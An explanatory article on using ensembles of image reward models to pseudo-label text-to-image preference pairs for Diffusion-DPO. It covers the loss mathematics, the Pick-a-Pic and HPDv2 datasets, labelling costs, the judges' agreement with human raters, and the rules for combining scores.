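# Labelling image preferences with an ensemble of reward models when human labels are scarce

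## What are preference labels for images, and why are human ones scarce?

A preference label records which of two images, both generated from the same text prompt, a person liked better. Developers of text-to-image generators use these labels to fine-tune a generator after its main training on very large collections of captioned pictures. The main training makes the images plausible but does not by itself make them what people want, and fine-tuning on preference labels is one way to bring them closer to that. Human labels are expensive, so much recent work uses a model to label the pairs instead. Often this is a reward model, a network that gives an image and its prompt a score meant to predict human preference. Several reward models form an ensemble when they score the same pair and a rule combines their scores into one label. That label is called a pseudo-label because no person chose it.

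This section first describes how training uses preference labels, because the harm a wrong pseudo-label can do depends on that. It then covers the supply of human labels.

### How a diffusion model learns

The generators in question are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. A training step takes an image x, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

x_t = α_t · x + σ_t · ε

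The timestep t sets the proportions of picture and noise, from a clean picture at t = 0 to only noise at the last timestep. The network takes the mixture x_t and a numerical encoding of the prompt, c, and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_t, c), where θ is the network's weights. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² over images, timesteps and draws of noise. The trained model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the estimated noise step by step.

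Ho, Jain and Abbeel described this way of training in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They also tried having the network predict the clean image, but this gave worse samples early in their experiments. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two predictions as equivalent in principle, since anyone who knows the mixture and the noise can work out the image.

Nobody can feasibly compute the probability that a diffusion model would produce a particular picture, but measuring how well the model removes noise from that picture takes little computation.

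### From a choice to a probability

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning image w and a losing image l. The standard statistical account of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, usually called the reward, this becomes

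P(A beats B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If two images have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. An image that leads by one point has a 0.73 chance, and one that leads by three points has a 0.95 chance. The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Under the model, the worse image is still preferred sometimes, most often when the two rewards are close.

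The older way to use such data has two stages: fit a reward model to the recorded choices, then train the generator by reinforcement learning to score well on it. Rafailov and colleagues removed the first stage for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Suppose a generator maximises some reward but pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a frozen starting copy of itself, the reference model. The best such generator p then satisfies

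r(x) = β log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β log Z

where Z depends on the prompt and not on the image. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and Z cancels, because both images share a prompt. The chance that w beats l now contains only probabilities that the generator and its reference model assign, and one can train the generator directly to make the recorded choices likely.

A diffusion model does not provide those probabilities. Wallace and colleagues used denoising errors in their place, which introduces some approximation, and called the method Diffusion-DPO.

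### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, write the loss with the help of a score for each image:

s(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, c)‖²

L = −E log sigmoid( −β ( s(w) − s(l) ) )

The score s(x) compares the denoising errors of the generator being trained and the reference model on the same noisy image. It is negative if fine-tuning has made the generator better at denoising that image and positive if it has made it worse. Because the score measures only this change, every image scores zero before training starts, regardless of its quality. The margin is −β(s(w) − s(l)), which is positive when denoising has improved more for the winner w than for the loser l. Its sign shows which image the generator implicitly ranks first, and its size shows how strongly.

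β began as the penalty for leaving the reference model. In the loss it acts as a scale, which fixes how small a difference in denoising error amounts to a confident verdict. The sigmoid turns the margin into a probability, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when the recorded winner gets a low one. E denotes the average over pairs, timesteps and noise. In practice each step draws a single random timestep per pair and runs both networks on both images.

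With β = 2000, a winner score of −0.0002 and a loser score of 0.0003, the difference is −0.0005 and the margin is 1. The sigmoid of the margin gives a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. At the start of training, every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, because the generator and the reference model are identical. If the labeller had marked the other image as the winner by mistake, the margin would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training would then push the generator to reverse a correct ranking, even though the images and the generator were the same as before.

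A winner score of +0.0005 and a loser score of +0.0010 would give the same margin of 1. The generator would have become worse at both images, only more so at the loser, yet the loss would be as low as for a real improvement. The label specifies which image should come out ahead but not how the generator should achieve this.

*ColorFLUX* (2026), which applies the method to colouring old photographs, uses β/2 where Karthik and colleagues use β, so equal values of β in the two papers need not mean equal settings. With β/2, the worked pair has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. Many newer generators also use rectified flow, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction of travel between noise and image, instead of the noise. The loss has the same form, but with velocity errors in place of noise errors, and in *ColorFLUX* β varies with the timestep.

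### The generator as a classifier of pairs

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, rewrite the loss in a way that makes the role of the label plain. Put the two images in arbitrary order, x⁰ and x¹, and let z be 1 if x¹ is the better one and 0 if x⁰ is. Let G be the probability that the generator's margin gives to x¹. The loss for the pair is then

−z log G − (1 − z) log(1 − G)

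This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a two-class classifier. Diffusion-DPO therefore trains the generator to act as a classifier of image pairs. It can predict which image is preferred in a pair that nobody has labelled, and we can measure its accuracy, though each prediction depends on the timestep and noise drawn.

In this form, the formula also accepts values of z between 0 and 1, which are called soft labels. If z = 0.8, the worked pair with its margin of 1 has a loss of 0.51. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the generator's probability is also 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39. A larger margin raises the loss again. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, though ever more slowly. A soft label can therefore convey a labeller's uncertainty to the generator, provided that a labeller who gives 0.8 is right about eight times in ten.

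In this formula, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is G − z, and its size determines how strongly a label affects the generator. At a margin of 1 in favour of the truly better image, the size is 0.27 for a correct label and 0.73 for a wrong one. At a margin of 3, it is 0.05 and 0.95. Wrong labels therefore have the most effect on pairs that the generator already ranks correctly by a wide margin, where correct labels have almost none. Random errors partly cancel over many pairs, but errors that all favour the same kind of image add up and move the generator towards that kind of image.

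### Two large collections of human labels

The usual training set for this work is Pick-a-Pic, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a free web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The team also piloted a version with four images and one without ties, but two images with ties gave better agreement between raters and kept users more engaged. They recruited through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, required a login, and banned users who judged implausibly fast. At the time of the paper, they had 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users.

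The second release, Pick-a-Pic v2, has 959,040 training pairs according to *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). Most users of the data drop the ties, which make up 12% of the total according to *Inversion-DPO* (2025). That leaves 851,293 pairs, spread over 58,960 prompts according to *FestDPO* (2026). The images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL.

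The set is less varied than its size suggests, so its labels carry less information than the same number of independent ones would. There are about 14 pairs per prompt, and the pairs overlap because the winning image stayed on the screen for the next round. The 959,040 pairs contain only 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and image. If no image had been reused, there would be nearly twice as many. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34.9% of the examples in the first release used a prompt that occurred more than 50 times. This repetition is useful in some ways. For example, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) regroups the pairs into longer lists of images for the same prompt.

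These preferences come from volunteers who enjoy making images with AI. Kirstain and colleagues count this as a strength, since the person judging also wrote the prompt and knew what it was for. They concede that some sexual or violent content remains and that some users may have judged carelessly. The choices are also hard for outsiders to predict. When the team asked friends and colleagues to judge the test pairs, their accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, with half a point given when only one side called a tie. Some of the outsiders' errors must come from not knowing what the user had in mind and some from inconsistency, but the figures don't show how much comes from each.

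The other large set is Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPDv2), by Wu and colleagues. They hired 50 contractors to label images, at 20 yuan an hour, and 7 more to check the work. The set contains 798,090 choices over 433,760 images. (The paper's abstract gives 433,760 as the number of pairs, but the reported group sizes add up to that number of images.) In the training part, one person ranked four images for each of 107,515 prompts, and each ranking yields six pairwise choices. Those six are not independent, and no second person ranked the same images, although the checkers reviewed at least a tenth of the work. In the much smaller test part, ten people ranked each group.

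Wu and colleagues also cleaned the prompts, many of which came from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. In DiffusionDB, 28.5% of prompts contain the word "artstation", the name of a website for digital artists. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as plain sentences without the style words. The other prompts are captions of ordinary photographs. Pham and colleagues consider the result less noisy than Pick-a-Pic but further from what people type on their own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts neglect logos and graphic design, that the 57 people may share biases, and that nobody studied the effect of image resolution.

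In HPDv2, annotators agreed with each other 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. As the Bradley-Terry model predicts, labels are least reliable for images of similar quality, which is what a good generator mostly produces. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for disagreement. Both datasets record one overall verdict per pair, so an image with better detail but a worse match to the prompt is recorded only as the winner or the loser.

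### What a label costs

Karthik and colleagues estimate that, at $0.05 a comparison, the roughly 959,000 judgements in Pick-a-Pic v2 cost $47,950. For their own synthetic dataset, Syn-Pic, five reward models did all the labelling for under $20. Generating its 232,000 images cost another $185.60.

The $47,950 figure estimates what it would cost to replace Pick-a-Pic's unpaid users with paid workers. The rate behind it originally comes from a different task. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) paid workers $0.05 to rate a single image on two questions. The median rating took 18 seconds, so the pay was about $10 an hour. Comparing two images may take more or less time.

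Other studies paid quite different rates. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) paid annotators $0.02 per multiple-choice question. The human study in *GenEval* (2023) cost $3,600 for 6,000 annotations. Each annotation was a series of questions about one image and took a minute or two. The table applies each rate to the same number of judgements.

| Source of the rate | Task | Price each | 959,000 judgements |
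|---|---|---|---|
| *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* | One multiple-choice question | $0.02 | $19,180 |
| Otani and colleagues | Two ratings of one image | $0.05 | $47,950 |
| *GenEval* | Series of questions on one image | $0.60 | $575,400 |

All three rows assume one judgement per pair, but careful labelling projects collect more. In the main dataset of *HPSv3* (2025), a newer human-labelled collection, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, after passing a test on pairs that professional artists had labelled. At five cents per judgement, collecting nine for every pair in Pick-a-Pic v2 would cost about $430,000.

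The machine figure also needs adjusting, because Syn-Pic is smaller. Four images for each of 58,000 prompts make 348,000 possible pairs, and human labels at five cents per pair would cost $17,400. That is still about 870 times the cost of the reward models, so the case for machine labelling does not depend on the exact rate. The type of judge matters more. Karthik and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can read images, would cost over $450 just to process the pictures.

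### Why old labels lose their value

Human preference labels become dated along with the images they were collected for. Existing labels are free to download, but they suit generators of the same generation as those images better than newer ones. Karthik and colleagues note that Pick-a-Pic v2 has images of 512 by 512 pixels, while most generators at the time of their paper made images of 1024 by 1024. HPDv2's training images come from CogView2, DALL·E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion, along with some real photographs.

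An old label still records correctly which of two images a person preferred, but that preference is relative. As Otani and colleagues point out, an image can win a comparison merely because its rival is weak. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator to denoise the winner well compared with the loser. If a modern generator already makes better pictures than either, it can learn little from the pair about its remaining faults, and may even be drawn towards the look of an older system. Anyone who wants labels for current images, or for a subject that public sets neglect, such as logo design, has to collect new ones and will have to do so again for the next generator. Human labels for these purposes are therefore scarce, even though millions of labels exist.

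Reward models can label new images the day a generator produces them, but the price of under $20 does not include collecting the human judgements used to train them. PickScore, one of the five models that labelled Syn-Pic, was trained on Pick-a-Pic, and another belongs to the family of models that Wu and colleagues trained on HPDv2. When such models label new images, they extrapolate from what volunteers and contractors preferred among the output of older generators.

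## Which models can judge a pair of images, and how often do they agree with people?

Any model that scores images can label a preference pair by scoring both images and picking the one with the higher score. A vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also takes images as input, can instead compare both images at once and name the better one. How often either kind of judge agrees with people depends on the pairs as much as on the judge. Published agreement rates for Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open VLMs from Alibaba, range from 50%, which is chance level, to 93%.

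### What the judges take in, and what they reward

CLIP has two networks trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. One turns the prompt into a list of numbers and the other turns the image into a list of the same length. The CLIP score is the inner product of the two lists. CLIP was not trained on human preferences, and its score mostly reflects whether the image contains the things named in the prompt. Pham and colleagues point out that it can miss failures of realism, visual quality and fine composition.

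The LAION aesthetic predictor has the opposite gap: it never reads the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject scores well. It is a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder, trained on people's ratings of how attractive pictures are. *HPSv3* found that it strongly favours oil paintings, and retrained it on 20,000 of its own images before using it to select photographs.

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS are image-text encoders fine-tuned on human choices. Their papers write the loss in different ways, but *HPSv3* shows that every version reduces to log(1 + exp(r_l − r_w)), the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability, where r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected images. These judges therefore differ mainly in the network they started from and the human choices they were trained on.

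ImageReward starts from BLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP. It was trained on 137,000 expert comparisons, the smallest training set of the four, going by the sizes in *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) and *HPSv3*. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), Su, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned generators against several reward models. Generators tuned with ImageReward made pictures that followed the prompts reasonably well but were less sharp and polished than those from generators tuned with HPSv3.

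Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning a large version of CLIP, ViT-H/14, on 583,747 Pick-a-Pic choices by 4,375 users. They counted a tie as half a win for each image and gave frequent prompts less weight. Training took under an hour on eight GPUs. Where PickScore and plain CLIP disagree, PickScore often picks the prettier image, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. *HPSv3* also reports overly saturated colours when PickScore is used to choose the best image over several rounds of refinement.

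Wu and colleagues made HPSv2 by fine-tuning the same CLIP ViT-H/14 on HPDv2. In the *HPSv3* comparison, HPSv2 gave identical scores to three recent generators that people could tell apart. MPS also builds on CLIP. Its makers collected 918,000 choices covering overall preference, aesthetics, detail and match to the prompt.

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, and was trained on 1.5 million pairs. It outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, so that training can treat some human labels as doubtful. Su and colleagues found that it favours photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt asks for. When they fine-tuned a generator with HPSv3 and prompted it for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

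VQAScore needs no preference data. Its score is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, so it measures how well the image matches the prompt and doesn't directly measure how good it looks.

A general VLM such as Qwen2.5-VL can also compare two images directly, following written instructions. Its answer may depend on which image comes first, so careful users run each comparison twice, with the order swapped. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL favours coherent content and a consistent style, and gives too little weight to cues such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed" in the prompt. Their human raters cared more about photorealism, even when the image missed some details of style. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on prompt relevance and aesthetic quality, but it penalised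 unreadable text, glitches at boundaries and misaligned layouts too little.

| Judge | Reads the prompt | Starting network | Human judgements used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Yes | CLIP | None |
| LAION predictor | No | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Ratings of single images |
| ImageReward | Yes | BLIP | 137,000 expert comparisons |
| PickScore | Yes | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 choices from Pick-a-Pic |
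| HPSv2 | Yes | CLIP ViT-H/14 | HPDv2 (798,000 choices) |
| MPS | Yes | CLIP | 918,000 choices from its own dataset |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.5 million pairs, old and new |
| VQAScore | Yes | Any suitable VLM | None |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | Itself | General image and text data |

### Agreement with human choices

The *HPSv3* team ran most of these judges on four sets of human choices: the test sets of Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageReward, and their own HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators and good real photographs. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) provide a fifth, harder test in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2), with 1,000 text-to-image pairs from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the image that people preferred. The ImageReward figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes from Su and colleagues,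 and Hu and colleagues ran VQAScore on the same VLM.

| Judge | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | ImageReward | HPDv3 | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 60.8 | 65.1 | 57.1 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| LAION predictor | 56.8 | 76.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 | – |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 54.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 54.7 |
| MPS | 63.1 | 83.5 | 67.5 | 64.3 | – |
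| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 66.8 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| VQAScore | – | – | – | – | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 56.6 | – | 50.4 |

In the Pick-a-Pic column, the figures for CLIP, the LAION predictor, ImageReward and PickScore come from Kirstain and colleagues' paper. Their scoring gives partial credit for ties, and random guessing scores 56.8%, so CLIP is only four points above chance and the LAION predictor is exactly at chance. The test set has just 500 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of about four points either way. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it scored 70.5% and the human judges, who were their friends and colleagues, scored 68.0%, but a gap that small could be luck.

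Judges do best on choices like those they were trained on. PickScore is well ahead of the other CLIP-based judges on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 beats it on HPDv2. HPSv3's training data included examples from all of the first four datasets, so only the MMRB2 column tests it on a dataset it wasn't trained on. It agrees with people on 60.2% of pairs there. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so HPSv3, PickScore and VQAScore are hard to rank on MMRB2.

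The LAION predictor scores 76.8% on HPDv2, higher than ImageReward, although it does not take the prompt as input. Most of the choices in that test set can evidently be predicted from the images alone, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can tell whether an image fits its prompt.

Some papers report how well a judge ranks whole generators. This is easier than labelling a single pair, because errors on single images largely cancel when scores are averaged over thousands of them. In the *HPSv3* comparison of 11 generators, the rank correlation with people was 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.81 for PickScore, where 1 would be a perfect match. On single pairs from HPDv3, both agree with people only about 65% of the time.

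### VLMs on recent images

Larger and newer VLMs do much better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMRB2. Qwen3-VL-32B agrees with people on 64.1% of the text-to-image pairs, GPT-5 on 70.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on 74.4%. These models are from 2025, and several newer generations have come out since. Every reward model in the table scores below Qwen3-VL-32B, which had no special training for the task. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because several reward models learned from images of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era and now have to judge much better ones. Training on preferences still helps when the starting network is the same, as PickScore scores 7.6 points above plain CLIP. The form of the question matters too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches 58.3% when VQAScore uses it, but only 50.4% when asked to compare two images.

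The five best VLMs on MMRB2 are all less accurate at ranking two images from the same generator than two from different ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls from 79.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 71.0% to 59.1%. Developers face this harder case when they make both images in each pair with the generator they plan to fine-tune. Asking the same VLM repeatedly and taking the majority answer raises accuracy by about one percentage point at most, averaged over all MMRB2 tasks.

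Smaller specialised judges have improved during 2026. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. It beats all open score-only reward models on MMRB2 and on GenAI-Bench, an older benchmark, and comes close to GPT-5. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in the benchmarks. *RubricRM* (2026) found pairs in GenAI-Bench with mismatched images or wrong labels, and filtered the set before using it. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark for these judges, warns that developers often adopt such models without adequate tests, which can lead to misaligned or unsafe generators.

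### Position, number and composition

An overall agreement rate does not show which mistakes a judge makes. To look for one kind, Su and colleagues reversed the usual test by keeping the image fixed and offering two captions, one correct and one wrong, so that differences in beauty could not affect the result. A judge passes if it scores the correct caption higher, and guessing yields 50%.

| Judge | Where objects are | Who does what to whom | How many objects |
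|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 48.9 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 52.0 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 50.6 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 85.9 | 66.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0 | 83.4 | 70.5 |

If a prompt asks for a cat under a table and the two images differ only in where the cat is, the four older judges' labels are close to random. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is far better at this, but it predicts overall preferences worse than any of the reward models. Su and colleagues attribute this to the form of preference data. The two images in a pair usually differ in style, flaws and content all at once, so a model can predict most choices from looks without learning to count.

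They also argue that fine-tuning on preferences destroys abilities the VLM already had, since HPSv3 scores lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all three tests. But they assume HPSv3 was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whereas the *HPSv3* paper names the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may be a difference between the two VLMs. Their own experiment is better evidence. A small Qwen3 model lost much of its visual understanding when they fine-tuned it on ImageReward's data. When they added pairs with one image and two captions to the training mix, the resulting judge kept far more of that understanding and still reached 66.3% on the ImageReward test set, about level with HPSv3.

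VLMs agree with people most often when the question is narrow. In a study for *RubricRL* (2025), ten annotators checked 1,000 combinations of a prompt and a single criterion, and OpenAI's o4-mini matched them in 94.8% of cases. No judge in MMRB2 agrees with people nearly that often on overall preference, which is harder to judge because it requires weighing one quality against another, and people differ in how they do that.

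### How far people agree with one another

Disagreement among people limits how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose a share q of people would choose the first image of a pair. Two people picked at random then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A perfect judge, which always picks the majority's choice, agrees with one random person with probability max(q, 1 − q). If q is 0.8, the two people agree 68% of the time, while the perfect judge agrees with a random person 80% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by predicting the majority's choice.

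Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs. If two people agree at an average rate a, the best possible score against single human votes lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Wu and colleagues found 65.2% agreement for two similar versions of Stable Diffusion. At that rate, a perfect judge would score between 65% and 78%, so a score in the sixties may be close to the best possible.

The limit rises if the test label combines several people's votes, because the majority of a large panel is more stable than one vote. This may be how the HPSv3 model scores 85.4% on HPDv2, even though *HPSv3* reports average agreement among annotators of 59.9% on that dataset. The paper reports 76.5% agreement for HPDv3.

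On MMRB2, people agree 95.3% of the time, so the formula puts the limit at 95% or more, and human disagreement can explain very little of the judges' errors. But Hu and colleagues reached that figure by filtering the pairs. They had three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, rate each pair, then dropped pairs with strong disagreement, near-ties or a tied vote, which left about half. The 95.3% is therefore the agreement rate for pairs on which people have a clear preference, not for pairs in general.

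### Why one judge scores 83% on one dataset and 93% on another

Pham and colleagues compared labels from Qwen2.5-VL with human labels on 5,000-pair subsets of Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPDv2. Qwen2.5-VL's labels matched the human labels on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPDv2 pairs. CLIP's labels matched on about 50% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs.

Both Qwen figures are far above the 56.6% and 50.4% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches on ImageReward's test set and on MMRB2, probably mainly because of how the pairs were chosen. Pham and colleagues ranked the pairs in each dataset by PickScore and kept the top 5,000, which removed many ambiguous ones. Hu and colleagues instead removed pairs that were easy to judge. Before hiring annotators, they had nine VLMs judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts were the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of the nine, so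 its 50.4% on MMRB2 excludes most of the pairs that were easy for it. Agreement on unsorted pairs should fall somewhere in between. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the newer Qwen3-VL-8B agrees with people on 62.2% of pairs from PickScore's data and 60.4% of pairs from HPSv3's. Qwen2.5-VL comes in several sizes, so these comparisons are rough, but a developer who plans to label raw pairs with a VLM of this class should expect agreement nearer 60% than 90%.

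Both subsets were sorted, so sorting cannot explain the ten-point gap between them, but the datasets differ in ways that would produce one. HPDv2 mixes strong generators with much weaker ones, so sorting is likely to leave pairs with an obvious winner. Pick-a-Pic compares a few generators of similar quality, often the same one at different settings. Wu and colleagues removed style words from many of the HPDv2 prompts, while Pick-a-Pic kept whatever users typed, including "8k" and "hyper-detailed", which Qwen2.5-VL underweights. Pick-a-Pic users could also choose an image for a reason that never appeared in the prompt, whereas HPDv2's annotators had no more information than the VLM receives. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes to the gap.

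Sorting by PickScore may keep pairs that differ mainly in beauty, which CLIP does not measure. This could explain why CLIP scores only 50% on a set without ambiguous pairs.

### An ensemble carries old labels over to new images

Because most reward models learned from large human datasets, an ensemble of them applies old human labels to new images.

Some of the judges also share starting networks or training data. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP ViT-H/14. HPSv3 starts from a different network, but 47% of its training pairs come from three older datasets: 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2 and 120,000 from ImageReward's data. An ensemble of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 therefore uses each of those datasets twice. Judges that share a network or data are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and a vote cannot remove a mistake that most of them make. VQAScore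 and a directly prompted VLM add no preference dataset, but they also share errors if both run on Qwen2.5-VL.

*HPSv3* shows how strongly training data affects a judge. It trained the same network separately on each older dataset and tested all the versions on HPDv3.

| Training data | Agreement on HPDv3 |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 64.9 |
| HPDv2 | 66.6 |
| The full mix, including HPDv3 | 76.9 |

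When trained only on the older datasets, the network scored at least ten points lower on the newer images than when trained on the full mix. The full mix was also larger, so the datasets differed in more than age. A better network also helps, since CLIP ViT-H/14 reached only 63.5% with the same full mix.

The published agreement rates do not apply to domains with few or no examples in the datasets, such as logos or technical drawings. A reward model still returns a score for these images, and the score does not indicate that they are unlike anything in the training data. Several judges may agree on a logo because training on other kinds of image led them all to favour detailed, photographic pictures.

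Training on many recent votes does not fully solve this. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare the output of competing models. The votes run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. They still found that preference scores largely failed to reflect factors that seldom decide a vote, such as whether every requested object is present.

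A developer in such a domain can directly measure how often each judge agrees with people. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on that rate is about five points either way, which is enough to identify a judge that does no better than chance but not to reliably rank two judges a few points apart. Collecting three opinions on each pair at five cents apiece would cost $60, though specialists would charge far more.

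## How are several judges' scores turned into one label?

Diffusion-DPO needs one label for each pair of images, but every judge in an ensemble scores each image. Different rules for combining these scores can lead to different winners. The rules also differ in how much of the judges' disagreement they preserve, which matters because disagreement is the main sign that a label is uncertain when no human has looked at the images.

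### Why raw scores cannot simply be added

Every judge has its own scale. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) scored images from Stable Diffusion XL with three judges. The average score was 11.30 for MPS, 0.826 for VQAScore and 5.95 for VILA, a model that rates how attractive an image is without reading the prompt.

VQAScore is a probability, so two images' scores can differ by at most 1. Suppose it gives 0.9 to an image that shows everything in the prompt and 0.3 to one that leaves half of it out. If MPS scores the incomplete image 0.8 higher, that image has the higher total, even though 0.6 is a very large gap for VQAScore and 0.8 may be an ordinary one for MPS.

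In theory, reward models trained on human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula share a unit, because a one-point lead always means the same chance of winning. But Lee and colleagues point out that a model can predict most choices correctly and still give scores that measure quality poorly. VQAScore, VILA and CLIP were not trained with that formula, so the theory does not apply to them.

### Normalised and weighted sums

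The usual way to put judges' scores on the same scale before summing them is to normalise them by subtracting each judge's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. The result depends on which images are used to calculate the average and standard deviation. If the images come from many prompts, part of the spread comes from some prompts scoring higher than others, which doesn't affect the difference between two images for the same prompt. A judge whose scores vary a lot between prompts therefore has small differences within pairs after normalising, and little influence on the sum.

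The table below gives invented normalised scores for one pair. Image A is more attractive but lacks an object specified in the prompt, and only VQAScore ranks it lower.

| Judge | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| MPS | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| PickScore | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ImageReward | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| VQAScore | −1.2 | 0.0 |

The main rules give this pair quite different labels:

| Rule | Image A | Image B | Label |
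|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.44 | 0.04 | A wins |
| Majority vote | 4 votes | 1 vote | A wins |
| Vote share | 0.8 | 0.2 | A wins with probability 0.8 |
| Unanimity | 4 votes | 1 vote | No label |
| Worst score | −1.2 | −0.1 | B wins |
| Average minus variance | −0.24 | 0.03 | B wins |
| One verdict per judge | 4 wins | 1 win | All five verdicts |

A weighted sum can favour either image, depending on the weights. With the other four judges weighted equally, B wins once VQAScore has more than 40% of the total weight.

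An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *AGFSync*, used a weighted sum in an early system that needed no human labels. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, and the generator made eight images for each. Gemini Pro turned each prompt into questions to which the correct answer was "yes", and a model that answers questions about pictures, BLIP-2, tried them on every image. The total score was

S = 0.35 × (share of correct answers) + 0.55 × CLIP score + 0.10 × VILA score

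with all three parts on a scale from 0 to 100. The image with the highest total became the winner and the one with the lowest became the loser.

Scores on the same range can still differ in how widely they spread. If a prompt has ten questions, one more correct answer adds 3.5 points to S. CLIP scores for images of the same prompt tend to lie close together, and a three-point lead in CLIP score adds only 1.65 points to S. The questions can therefore decide most pairs even though CLIP has the largest weight. Even with equal spreads, someone has to choose the weights, and Lee and colleagues note that the best choice may vary with the prompt. A prompt for "seven red apples" calls for more weight on content than a prompt for "a beautiful sunset".

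### Counting votes

Voting avoids the problem of scale because it uses only which image each judge scores higher. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) counts +1 or −1 for each judge and uses the sign of the sum as the label. Its judges include CLIP, HPS, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor. With four judges the sum can be zero, and the pair then has no effect on training because the gradient is proportional to the label.

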